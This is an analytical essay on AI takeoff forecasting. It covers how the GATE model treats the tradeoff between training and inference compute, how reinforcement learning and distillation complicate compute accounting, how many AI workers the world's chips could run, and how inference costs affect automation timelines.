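The *GATE* paper doesn't report how automation dates respond to the maximum multiplier or the slope. Epoch AI promised a follow-up with more detailed results in its March 2025 launch announcement, and says in the documentation that a sensitivity analysis is planned. Meanwhile, it lists the settings that have mattered most in its experience, which don't include the multiplier or the slope: the training requirement for all tasks, the width of the range over which automation rises, and the returns to hardware and software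 research.

The default multiplier in *GATE* has the same effect on the range of tasks AI can perform as lowering every training requirement by 2.5 OOMs. If effective training compute grows by half an OOM a year, AI can perform every task five years sooner. Reducing the slope from 2 to 1 doubles the effect to 5 OOMs, or ten years. Across all the values that *GATE* allows, the multiplier can replace between 0.75 and 7 OOMs of training compute.

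However, lowering the training requirement also reduces the runtime compute each digital worker needs, while raising the maximum multiplier only allows the planner to use workers who need extremely large amounts of it. At the default settings, a training run of 10³⁴ FLOP brings every task within range, but a worker on the hardest tasks needs 10²⁹ FLOP a year, which is 100,000 times the minimum. If the planner had another 10³⁴ FLOP for runtime that year and used all of it on those tasks, it would get 100,000 workers, compared with 3.6 billion people in the world's labour force.

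One can estimate how much training compute the tradeoff saves when there must also be enough workers. Suppose that a year's runtime compute equals the compute of the largest training run, and that the planner wants 3.6 billion digital workers, each using as much runtime compute as the hardest tasks require. A run of $10^{36.5}$ FLOP would allow about 3 trillion workers, 2.9 OOMs more than needed. As in Davidson's model, dividing this surplus by $1+m$ gives the number of OOMs by which training compute could be reduced.

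| Slope | Training saved if AI only has to be able to do every task | Training saved if there must be 3.6 billion workers | Multiplier used in the second case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| m = 1 | 5 OOMs | 1.5 OOMs | 30 |
| m = 2 | 2.5 OOMs | 1.0 OOMs | 90 |
| m = 4 | 1.25 OOMs | 0.6 OOMs | 230 |

In the second case, the planner runs out of chips long before it reaches the default maximum of 100,000, or even the lowest maximum that *GATE* allows, so changing the maximum doesn't affect this date. Changing the slope from 4 to 1 moves the date by about 0.9 OOMs of training compute, which is less than two years at half an OOM a year.

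On Greenblatt's question, the multiplier therefore has a large effect on the share of tasks that AI can perform and a much smaller one on when AI could replace the people who do them. This calculation is rough. It keeps the growth of compute fixed, although in *GATE* earlier automation would increase output and investment in chips. It also assumes more workers than the hardest tasks are likely to need. If only one person in 100 does such work, the useful multiplier rises to about 2,000 and the saving to 1.6 OOMs when $m$ is 2.

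The default maximum is also generous. Epoch AI took 4 OOMs as the middle of the range that Villalobos and Atkinson gave for different kinds of task, and added one because developers can also save runtime compute by training small models for longer. It then applied all 5 OOMs to every task in the economy. Most measurements support much less, and MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that gains level off after a certain number of tokens. The error has little effect on forecasts of output, since the planner would rarely use such a high multiplier. But someone who reads the predicted share of automated tasks as a forecast of lost jobs could expect those losses years too early.

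*GATE*'s solution method may also have a problem. When AI can supply only a tiny number of digital workers for a task, people should keep doing it too. The equations allow this, but *GATE* describes a solution method that spreads people evenly over only the tasks that are not automated. If the program does the same, a high multiplier could take people away from a task before there are enough digital workers to replace them.

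Anyone can test these effects on the *GATE* website. The program searches numerically for the planner's best choices and sometimes fails to find them, so Epoch AI recommends changing the settings slightly when a result looks odd, to see whether it persists.

### Compute that GATE leaves out

Greenblatt also objected that *GATE* divides chips only between training and running digital workers, and leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments. He believed that AI developers were using more compute for research than for either training or useful inference. In the simulation, the planner improves software by spending money, without giving up any chips. *GATE* therefore overstates both the amount of training and the number of digital workers.

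Greenblatt's strongest criticism was that some assumptions were "fatal" because they in effect ignored AI's superhuman speed and quality. In the formula for digital workers, for example, once the training run is large enough for a task, a further thousandfold increase makes the worker neither better at the task nor cheaper to run. AI in *GATE* doesn't speed up research directly either, because progress in chips and algorithms depends on how much money the planner invests in them. Even a brilliant AI researcher helps only by making the economy more productive, which lets the planner invest more. Greenblatt found even the fast scenario on the website, with inputs at the 95th percentile, much slower than his own median expectation.

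If better training keeps making workers more productive, the planner undervalues training, most of all in the late stages, when AI can already do most tasks. Using chips for experiments would similarly take compute away from runtime to speed up later progress. Both objections suggest that digital workers would have less compute at first, but that each unit of it would eventually produce more.

Physical limits on training are a reason to put more compute into runtime instead. *GATE* cites a study by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, which found that moving data between chips could severely limit training runs larger than about $10^{28}$ to $10^{31}$ physical FLOP. *GATE* assumes by default that software can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as in 2025, so the training run of $10^{36.5}$ effective FLOP for automating all tasks would need at least $10^{32.5}$ physical FLOP, which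 is above the study's whole range. Digital workers on separate tasks don't face the same limit because they can run on separate groups of chips. If training runs stopped growing for this reason, longer thinking might be the only way to automate the last tasks, however expensive the workers were.

Unlike any real company, the planner owns all the chips, trains one model for everybody, and by default knows in advance that AI will eventually be able to do every task. At the default settings, it immediately puts 20% of world output into AI development, nearly $20 trillion a year, which the launch announcement calls unrealistic. Competing developers would duplicate each other's training runs, and investors who doubted that full automation was possible would pay for fewer chips. An optional setting adds such doubts, which slows investment and automation. Epoch AI recommends using *GATE* to study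 general patterns and regards its specific numbers as much less reliable.

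## Reinforcement learning and distillation, where training and inference overlap

The planner in *GATE* has to choose between running today's AI and training a better one. A developer of reasoning models often does both at once, because in reinforcement learning a model learns from answers it has just generated. Generating them takes the same computation as answering a customer, but its purpose is to improve the weights. In distillation, one model's answers become training data for another. Both methods use inference to make lasting changes to a model's weights, so a forecaster has to decide whether to count that inference as training compute or runtime compute.

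### How reinforcement learning trains a reasoning model

A model first goes through pre-training, a long stage in which it learns to predict text. Everything after that is post-training, which for reasoning models includes a lot of reinforcement learning. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a loop in which the developer picks a batch of problems and the model writes several attempts at each. For example, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, mostly used batches of 48 mathematics problems with 16 attempts at each, and let the model think for up to 12,288 tokens per attempt.

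Next, a grader scores every attempt. For mathematics or code, the grader can be a program that checks the answer or runs tests. Where no program can judge the answer, it is usually another AI model. A common method, GRPO, then compares each score with the other scores on the same problem:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{average score of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

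If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, while the others score 0, each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training software adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. The old model's attempts quickly become outdated, so the developer has to keep generating new batches with the updated model.

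If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, although generating them took just as much compute. With 16 attempts at a time, the model would therefore learn almost nothing from a problem it solves once in a million attempts. This is one reason reinforcement learning depends on good pre-training.

### Most of the time, but a quarter of the operations

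Generation takes up most of the time in many reinforcement learning runs. The table shows measurements from Gholipour and colleagues and from two papers on faster training systems, *EfficientRollout* (2026) and *History Rhymes* (2025).

| Source | Setting | Generation's share of time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Answers of ordinary length | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Long chains of thought | 58% |
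| *EfficientRollout* | Model with 7 billion parameters | 58% to 71% |
| *History Rhymes* | Code, up to 16,000 tokens | 84% |
| *History Rhymes* | Mathematics, up to 16,000 tokens | 91% |
| *History Rhymes* | 32,000 tokens or more | over 95% |

Takeoff models measure compute in operations, though, and generation usually takes fewer of them than updating the weights. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts 2 FLOP per parameter for generating each token and 6 for processing it again to update the weights, so generation is a quarter of the total. Generation takes much more time than the updates because the model writes one token at a time, and because chips that finish early sit idle until the longest attempt ends. In one batch that *EfficientRollout* describes, 99% of the attempts finished within 30 seconds and the last one took about 123.

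The share of operations is higher if the developer throws attempts away. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts generated tokens and trained tokens separately for this purpose. If the developer trains on a fraction $k$ of the generated tokens, then

$$\text{generation's share of FLOP} = \frac{2}{2+6k} = \frac{1}{1+3k}$$

This is half if the developer keeps a third of the attempts, and 77% if it keeps a tenth.

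Grading can also use a lot of compute. For *Thomson* (2026), a family of language models, the developer set aside 32 Nvidia B200 chips throughout each reinforcement learning stage to run the model that graded answers, and counted them in its training compute figure.

### How much reinforcement learning developers use

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has disclosed more about its training compute than most developers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 5,000 GPU-hours for all post-training, or 0.2% of the 2.66 million used for pre-training. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model built on the same base, took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pre-training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the company's post-training budget was more than 10% of the cost of pre-training.

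Reinforcement learning's share of FLOP is probably lower than its share of GPU-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training, but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning (1% to 10% in their appendix). R1-Zero's 3.75% of GPU-hours might then be less than 2% of FLOP.

Some smaller developers still use very little compute for reinforcement learning. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 763 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning run behind the released model and about 25,000 for the main phase of continued pre-training. That count excludes failed runs and tests.

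Less public information is available about the leading closed models. Khatri and colleagues cite statements by OpenAI and xAI that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3 and by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4. These ratios come without a starting value. There seems to be no public estimate of how training compute is split between pre-training and reinforcement learning for any leading closed model of 2026.

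### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT. If that trend had continued, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year. OpenAI hasn't published a figure for either model.

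Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to reasoning methods. Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new methods, developers could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's example, a developer that once needed to spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold reduction is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between tests.

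OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, data and experimental compute to do so, and was under pressure because Anthropic's models were better at coding. Kourabi and Patel (2026) go further in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, claiming that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share a base model, GPT-4o. If they are right, a forecaster who tracked only pre-training would have seen almost no progress at OpenAI between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

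Epoch AI didn't expect training compute to keep falling. It cited an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would catch up within eight months, and further growth would then need a much larger total budget. The share of compute that DeepSeek reported for post-training rose more slowly, roughly tripling during 2025. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there is no public estimate of its training compute, so outsiders can't check the prediction.

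### What more reinforcement learning achieves

Khatri and colleagues ran more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments to find out how performance grows with reinforcement learning compute $C$. The gains follow an S-curve:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $R$ is the share of attempts that are correct, $R_0$ is its starting value, and $A$ is the ceiling it approaches with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. When fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, the curve closely predicted the second half.

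The performance ceiling depends on the method. Using more precise numbers in the calculations of the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, a gap that no amount of extra compute would have closed under the old method. Starting with a better model also helps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, notes that a larger model in these experiments matched the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

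The ceiling is hard to find without a very long run. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits its results with both an S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which has no ceiling. Both fit well over the range it tested, but extrapolating them by several orders of magnitude would produce very different forecasts.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied pre-training and reinforcement learning together, which is too expensive to do with large models. They trained small models on records of human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles with known solutions. Their results fit the formula

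$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\times\log_{10}\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $L$ is the model's prediction error after pre-training, $N$ its number of parameters, $T$ the number of pre-training tokens, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed reference amount of compute. Models with lower error were better at any given amount of reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more data also improved faster. According to this formula, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million.

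Those shares apply to solving a puzzle on the first attempt. For solving it at least once in 16 attempts, reinforcement learning helped the larger models little, and additional pre-training was often better. Much of the effect of reinforcement learning here was therefore to reduce the number of attempts needed. If a model solves a puzzle about once in 16 tries, and further training lets it succeed the first time, each solution takes about a sixteenth of the runtime compute. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning also brought out some correct moves that the model had almost never chosen before.

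### Turning answers into training data

Distillation transfers what one model has learned to another. DeepSeek first used large amounts of reinforcement learning to train specialist versions of V3.2 in mathematics, programming and four other fields. The specialists then generated training data for the final model. It performed only slightly worse than each specialist in that specialist's field, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap.

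If the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model from the start makes a million attempts at various problems, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, generating them takes 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. If a program then finds that a tenth of the attempts are correct, and the developer trains an existing 10-billion-parameter model on those, the training takes 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Generating the data therefore takes about 33 times as much compute as training on it.

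The smaller model uses a tenth as much compute for each answer. If it does as well as the larger one on such problems, then after about 1.1 million answers it has saved as much compute as the whole process used. The savings continue for as long as anyone uses the model, and the developer can train other models on the same data.

Published figures often leave this compute out. DeepSeek-V3 learned its reasoning from the company's R1 models, but its 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training don't include training those models. If training the teacher took about 100,000 GPU-hours, as R1-Zero did, it used about 20 times as much compute as all of V3's post-training. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, describes two ways of counting the compute used to train the same student, one that includes the teacher's computation and one that leaves it out if the developer has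 already saved the results.

There are no separate figures for what the leading developers spend on generating synthetic data, meaning training data that AI models write. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up between 10% and 23% of the money that OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai spent on compute for research and development. The rest included synthetic data, experiments and unreleased models, but Denain and Wu couldn't say how much of it went to synthetic data.

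### Training compute as a single number

Both Davidson's model and *GATE* calculate which tasks AI can perform from one figure for training compute. The distillation example shows how much that figure depends on what is counted. If the smaller model was pre-trained on 10 trillion tokens, its own training took 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Including the million attempts adds only 0.3%. Including the larger model's training, another 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, makes the total 11 times as large. At half an OOM a year, that is about two years of growth. Epoch AI raises the question of what to count in its article on GPT-5 and leaves it open.

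Distillation complicates a takeoff model less than it might seem, because the teacher's training run is already in the data, often as the largest run, and it determines what AI can do. The student mostly does the same work with less compute, so the model should treat distillation as lowering the runtime requirement, which increases the number of digital workers.

Reinforcement learning is harder to account for because equal amounts of FLOP no longer mean equal capability. Effective compute can account for some of this. If new methods achieve the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training, Davidson's model can treat that as one order of magnitude of software progress. But it applies the same progress to running AI, so it forecasts that the same chips would support 10 times as many digital workers. If the developer instead shrinks the AI model and its training data in proportion, leaving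 about a third of the parameters, and the new AI model writes 20 times as much text per task, each task takes about six times as much runtime compute as before. The forecast number of workers is then about 60 times too high.

With separate software multipliers for training and running models, a single figure for training compute might still work if developers keep a stable split between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The best share in the chess experiments changed only from 20% to 28%, which a forecaster could ignore. But a single figure fails while post-training is growing from a small fraction of pre-training to a similar size. When post-training was 1% of pre-training, tripling it added about 2% to total compute and, according to Epoch AI, helped at least as much as tripling pre-training. That advantage disappears as the two approach the same size, so a forecaster who extends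 a trend from the transition years will expect too much from each additional order of magnitude of training compute.

### Whether to keep two categories

The simplest response is to keep *GATE*'s split between fixed and recurring costs and sort compute by its purpose. The million attempts then count as training, because the developer made them to improve a model. Gholipour and colleagues give some technical support for this view. Developers generate attempts with the same software they use to serve customers, but the work differs in practice because each round of training has to wait for the slowest attempts.

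The rule is harder to apply if the attempts began as answers to paying customers. Generating them used runtime compute, and turning them into training data later took almost no more. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. In that case, the same computation answered queries for Anthropic and produced training data for MiniMax. A forecaster can count such compute once, as runtime, and assign none to the data. The world total is then correct, but training the student model appears to take less compute than it would for a developer without customers or a rival to copy.

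Another option is to keep training and runtime compute as separate categories and add an exchange rate between them, as in the tradeoff that Villalobos and Atkinson measured. This works when a model makes a million attempts at one problem and nobody reuses the solution. The attempts make up for a smaller training run on that problem, but the next problem takes another million. Once a developer trains a model on the results, however, the benefit carries over to similar problems, and the tradeoff formula leaves that out. One could add a second rate, between reinforcement learning and pre-training, but it would have to change quickly. On Epoch AI's figures, a dollar of reinforcement learning was worth at least 100 dollars of pre-training when spending on reinforcement learning was a hundredth of spending on pre-training. If tripling either one still helps equally once spending on the two is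 equal, the rate falls to 1.

The remaining option is to use more categories. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) recommends that developers separately report the compute used for generating attempts, grading them and updating weights. The paper is about components for robots and does not discuss takeoff, but its experiments show that similar totals can be divided very differently. The experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a roughly fixed compute budget. When simple rules did the grading, the best runs used about 72% of the compute for updates. When a 7-billion-parameter model did the grading, the best runs used 44%, partly because grading took some of the budget.

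In the distillation example, this kind of accounting counts 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for generating attempts, almost none for grading, and 6 × 10¹⁹ for updates, regardless of who first requested the answers. This is the clearest of the three descriptions, but forecasters also need to know how much each category contributes to capability, which hardly anyone has measured outside small experiments.

For automation models, more detail seems worthwhile mainly for training compute. Separate entries for pre-training and reinforcement learning, with generation and grading counted in the latter, would have been enough to represent the change from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Runtime compute could stay as it is. The formula from the chess experiments has this form, but Shen and colleagues fitted it to models with at most a billion parameters. They found a similar pattern in one model trained on mathematical text, but a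 forecaster would still have to guess the values for larger models.

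## How many reasoning AI workers can run, and when automation follows

Once a developer has trained a reasoning model, the number of workers it can supply depends on how many chips it has and how long the model thinks. With $C$ for the compute per second available to run AI, $r$ for the runtime requirement and $\iota$ for the inference multiplier,

$$\text{digital workers} = \frac{C}{r \times \iota}$$

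A convenient value for $r$ is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the common estimate of the human brain's compute. Davidson used 10¹⁶ FLOP/s with 2020 algorithms. He assumed that software efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, which lowers his figure to about 2 × 10¹⁵ by 2026. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a worker needs about one H100 chip at a multiplier of 1 and about 100 chips at a multiplier of 100.

A chip can run all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as long as a 40-hour job. The extra hours help with work that can wait, such as writing software, but not with answering telephone calls in the busiest hour. The worker counts below leave out this factor of 4.2 unless noted.

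### How far the world's chips go

The world's stock of AI chips passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that this measure compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit operations. The total includes chips not yet installed, and most of the estimates behind it could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

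Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, capacity would reach about 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later. The number of AI agents the chips can serve grew faster, by 4.6-fold, because newer chips have more and faster memory.

A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), describes how Epoch AI calculates that second figure. Epoch AI assumes that each agent has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and processes about 1,000 new tokens per request. Under these assumptions, one Nvidia GB300 can serve as many agents as eight of the older H200s, a far bigger advantage than it has in raw 8-bit speed. In a test with a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved only about half the calculated throughput. Epoch AI also expects growth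 to slow, partly because Nvidia's next chip should serve only about 2.2 times as many agents as the GB300.

The next table shows how many AI workers 40 million H100s could run, and how long it would take from the end of 2026 to reach 3.6 billion workers, the size of the world's labour force in *GATE*. It assumes that every chip runs AI workers. If half the chips are used for training and experiments, there are half as many workers.

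| Inference multiplier | Workers on 40 million H100s | Years to 3.6 billion workers, if capacity grows 2.6-fold a year | Years if it grows 4.6-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 million | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 4 million | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 400,000 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 11.9 | 7.5 |

If a model that could do every job appeared tomorrow, the chips could replace about 1% of the world's workers, and far fewer if the model had to think for a long time. The lower rows extrapolate the growth rates too far to be reliable. A multiplier of 100 for the whole workforce would require 360 billion H100-equivalents, so most of the improvement would have to come from better algorithms.

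Davidson's 10 trillion AGIs are not in conflict with this, because they would run on about half a million times as much effective compute as all of today's chips provide. Whether runtime compute is the limit depends on how large the training run for full automation turns out to be. Suppose the run takes four months (10⁷ seconds) on a tenth of the world's chips. All the chips together then perform $F/10^6$ operations a second, where $F$ is the size of the run, and they can replace the whole workforce if

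$$F \geq 3.6\times10^{9} \times 10^{6} \times r \times \iota$$

With $r$ at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that is about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP without extra thinking and 4 × 10³² at a multiplier of 100. If full automation takes a run of 10³⁶ FLOP, the supply of chips matters little, even at a multiplier of 10,000. But a multiplier of 10 is enough to make chips the constraint if automation takes only 10³¹.

### What real agents need

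A count of agents based on FLOP could be badly wrong, since memory often limits real agents before FLOP does. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, avoid this problem by starting from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They estimate how many chips can be made with the memory shipped from 2025 to 2027, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can serve at once.

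The summary in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the result at 33 to 171 million agents running the best current models. Working nonstop, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. Li and Bye caution that some of this hardware will start work later because data centers take time to build.

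The range for the best models is between a third of an agent and nearly two agents per chip, assuming 100 million H100-equivalents. One chip per worker is therefore a reasonable round number, though it was originally based on a guess about the brain.

These agents already reason at length, so a multiplier on Li and Bye's numbers should cover only thinking beyond what the models normally do. Li and Bye estimate that the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Top-tier agents could match those workers' hours by the end of 2027, but if each task took ten times the usual thinking, the agents would do only as much work as 14 to 70 million people. However, agents can work much faster than people, so an hour of an agent's time may be worth several human hours on tasks it does well.

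### A timing example

Davidson's thresholds can show how thinking time affects automation dates. They are 10³² FLOP for 20% of cognitive tasks and 10³⁶ for all of them. If effective training compute grows by a steady 0.5 OOMs a year, the average in his simple calculation, full automation comes eight years after the largest run reaches 10³² FLOP.

Suppose longer thinking can make up for one missing OOM of training, which requires a multiplier of 10 if the tradeoff slope is 1. AI can then do 20% of tasks with a training run of 10³¹ and all tasks with a run of 10³⁵. Both milestones come two years earlier, so takeoff runs from year −2 to year 6 and still takes eight years.

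The shift in years is the number of OOMs saved divided by the growth rate in OOMs per year. If training compute grew by a full OOM a year, the same technique would bring everything forward by only one year, and takeoff would take four years.

Moving chips away from training has a smaller effect. If developers halve the share of compute that goes to training and keep it there, the largest training run is 0.3 OOMs smaller than it would have been, so every threshold arrives about 0.6 years later. The delay doesn't grow, because training compute still increases at the same rate. But if they halve the share every two years, growth slows from 0.5 to 0.35 OOMs a year, and takeoff lengthens from 8 years to more than 11. Forecasts therefore depend heavily on whether a shift toward inference happens once or continues.

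The same applies to thinking time. If methods improve during takeoff, so that longer thinking saves nothing at the start but an order of magnitude by the end, takeoff shortens to six years. If longer thinking saves an order of magnitude on the easiest tasks but nothing on the hardest, takeoff lengthens to ten years. The measurements so far fit the second pattern better, because work that is hard to check gains least from longer thinking.

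### When there are too few chips

So far the example assumes enough chips to run everyone's replacement at the higher multiplier. If there aren't enough, AI can do all tasks in year 6 but can't replace all the people who do them.

Each further year of growth adds compute for running AI and reduces the thinking each worker needs. With a slope of 1, the number of workers rises by one OOM a year until the largest run reaches 10³⁶, and by half an OOM a year after that. The table shows the results for different chip supplies. It assumes that the easiest fifth of tasks need too little compute for chips ever to limit them, so takeoff always begins in year −2.

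| Workers the chips could run when training reaches 10³⁶ FLOP | Full automation | Length of takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 trillion | year 6 | 8 years |
| 36 billion | year 7 | 9 years |
| 3.6 billion | year 8 | 10 years |
| 360 million | year 10 | 12 years |

In the second row, the largest training run in year 7 is half an order of magnitude short of 10³⁶, so each worker needs about three times the normal runtime compute. By then the chips could run 11 billion ordinary workers, or about 3.6 billion that think for longer. In the last two rows, longer thinking doesn't change the date of full automation, and takeoff is longer only because it starts sooner.

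Takeoff lengthens in this way only if chips are plentiful for the first tasks and scarce for the last ones. *GATE*'s billionfold range of runtime requirements produces that pattern. In the 36 billion case, Davidson's hundredfold difference would leave too few chips at the start as well. Takeoff couldn't begin until about year 0.6 with or without longer thinking, but longer thinking would still move its end from year 8 to year 7, shortening takeoff by a year. The spread in runtime requirements across tasks therefore determines here whether longer thinking lengthens or shortens takeoff, yet forecasters have paid much less attention to runtime requirements than to training requirements.

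A shortage of workers also changes the effect of moving chips away from training, because those chips can run more AI. If the slope is 1 and training's share of chips falls from 50% to 25%, compute for running AI rises by half and full automation comes only about six weeks later. If training's share instead falls from 90% to 45%, compute for running AI rises to 5.5 times its previous level and full automation comes about five months sooner. The date changes little in either case, as one would expect near the best split between training and running AI.

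### How partial automation changes the example

A steady growth rate of 0.5 OOMs a year in training compute leaves out AI's own contribution to research. Davidson found that this contribution makes takeoff about 2.5 times as fast. To include it, we can assume that training compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year until AI can do 20% of tasks, then by an average of 1.25 OOMs a year until it can do all of them. There are enough chips in every case.

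| OOMs of training that longer thinking saves | Takeoff without AI's help in research | Takeoff with AI's help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | year 0 to 8 | year 0 to 3.2 |
| 1 on every task | year −2 to 6 | year −2 to 1.2 |
| 1 on the easiest tasks, none on the hardest | year −2 to 8 | year −2 to 2 |
| 2 on the easiest tasks, 1 on the hardest | year −4 to 6 | year −4 to 0 |

An equal saving on every task still brings takeoff forward by two years without changing its length, but the third row changes. Without AI's help in research, longer thinking on the easiest tasks doesn't change the date of full automation. With that help, full automation comes 1.2 years sooner because research speeds up earlier, even though longer thinking doesn't help at all with the hardest tasks. This result depends on some of the easiest tasks being useful for research. If AI first automates customer service, the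 benefit to research is small.

How much time an OOM of savings gains also depends on when it arrives. Well before takeoff, it saves two years. In Davidson's toy version of the feedback, progress is much faster by the time 2.5 OOMs remain, and the next OOM would take only about 0.8 years. A developer who finds a better way to use thinking time at that stage therefore gains much less calendar time. Halving training's share then would cause a delay of about 0.3 years instead of 0.6.

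A faster takeoff also leaves less time for the world's stock of chips to grow. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, it becomes about 2,000 times larger during an eight-year takeoff but only about 20 times larger during a 3.2-year one, so full automation would arrive with about a hundredth as many chips in the faster takeoff. Better software can make up for this, but only if it also reduces the compute needed to run AI. AI research can improve chip designs too, but Davidson's model includes a delay before new designs reach production, because manufacturers may have to upgrade or build factories first. If research speeds up more than chip production does, there can be a shortage of runtime compute in a fast takeoff even if there would be a surplus in a slow one.

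### Whether thinking stays expensive

Even with enough chips, a business will use AI workers only if they cost less than people. At an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour for an H100, a worker at a multiplier of 1 costs $2 an hour and one at a multiplier of 100 costs $200. Very few people earn that much, so the first AI able to do a job could be too expensive to replace anyone.

Ord thinks these costs will last. He argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer reasoning, which users have to pay for each time. As developers get less from larger pre-training runs, more of AI's progress would depend on spending more on every task.

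Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the cost of any particular task falls quickly. Developers train smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones, teach models to reason more briefly, and find ways to serve the same model with less computation. Chips also get cheaper. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In its example, replicating the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 when an AI first does it. Two years later, the same task could cost $500 if costs fall tenfold a year, or $2,000 if they fall fivefold.

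At those rates, two to three years of progress cancel out a multiplier of 100. The threefold fall that Epoch AI found on FrontierMath over eight months equals about fivefold a year, at the low end of its range. Epoch AI says the decline might slow because there may be a minimum size for a model with strong general abilities, and small models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle. These small models also do especially well on benchmarks, so prices for benchmark performance may fall faster than prices for useful work.

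Much of this dispute goes away once one separates the newest capabilities from older ones. In the analysis that Epoch AI criticises, Ord looked at models that were the best available when they came out. Each new generation can be expensive at first, even as the previous generation's capabilities become cheap. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found both patterns in a large collection of past and current prices for running benchmarks. Much of the progress on advanced benchmarks depended on more costly models, but the price of reaching a given score fell very quickly in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

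In the timing example, high initial costs add a delay between when AI can do a task and when using AI is worth the money. If an AI worker first costs ten times as much as a person, the delay is 1 to 1.4 years at Epoch AI's rates. If this cost ratio is the same for every task, automation comes later but takeoff is just as long. If the ratio rises from 1 for the first tasks to 1,000 for the last, takeoff becomes three to four years longer. Ord's argument therefore affects the length of takeoff most if harder tasks need ever more thinking relative to what people would charge for them.

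The available evidence suggests that, so far, AI hasn't become more expensive relative to human workers as it has improved. Redwood Research reports that leading models cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks they complete half the time, and that this share hasn't risen with newer models. This is stronger evidence against Ord's worry than falling prices are, because it concerns the newest models. It is weaker evidence that AI can replace workers, because an AI that fails half the time needs someone to check its work, and that person's time can cost much more than the AI.

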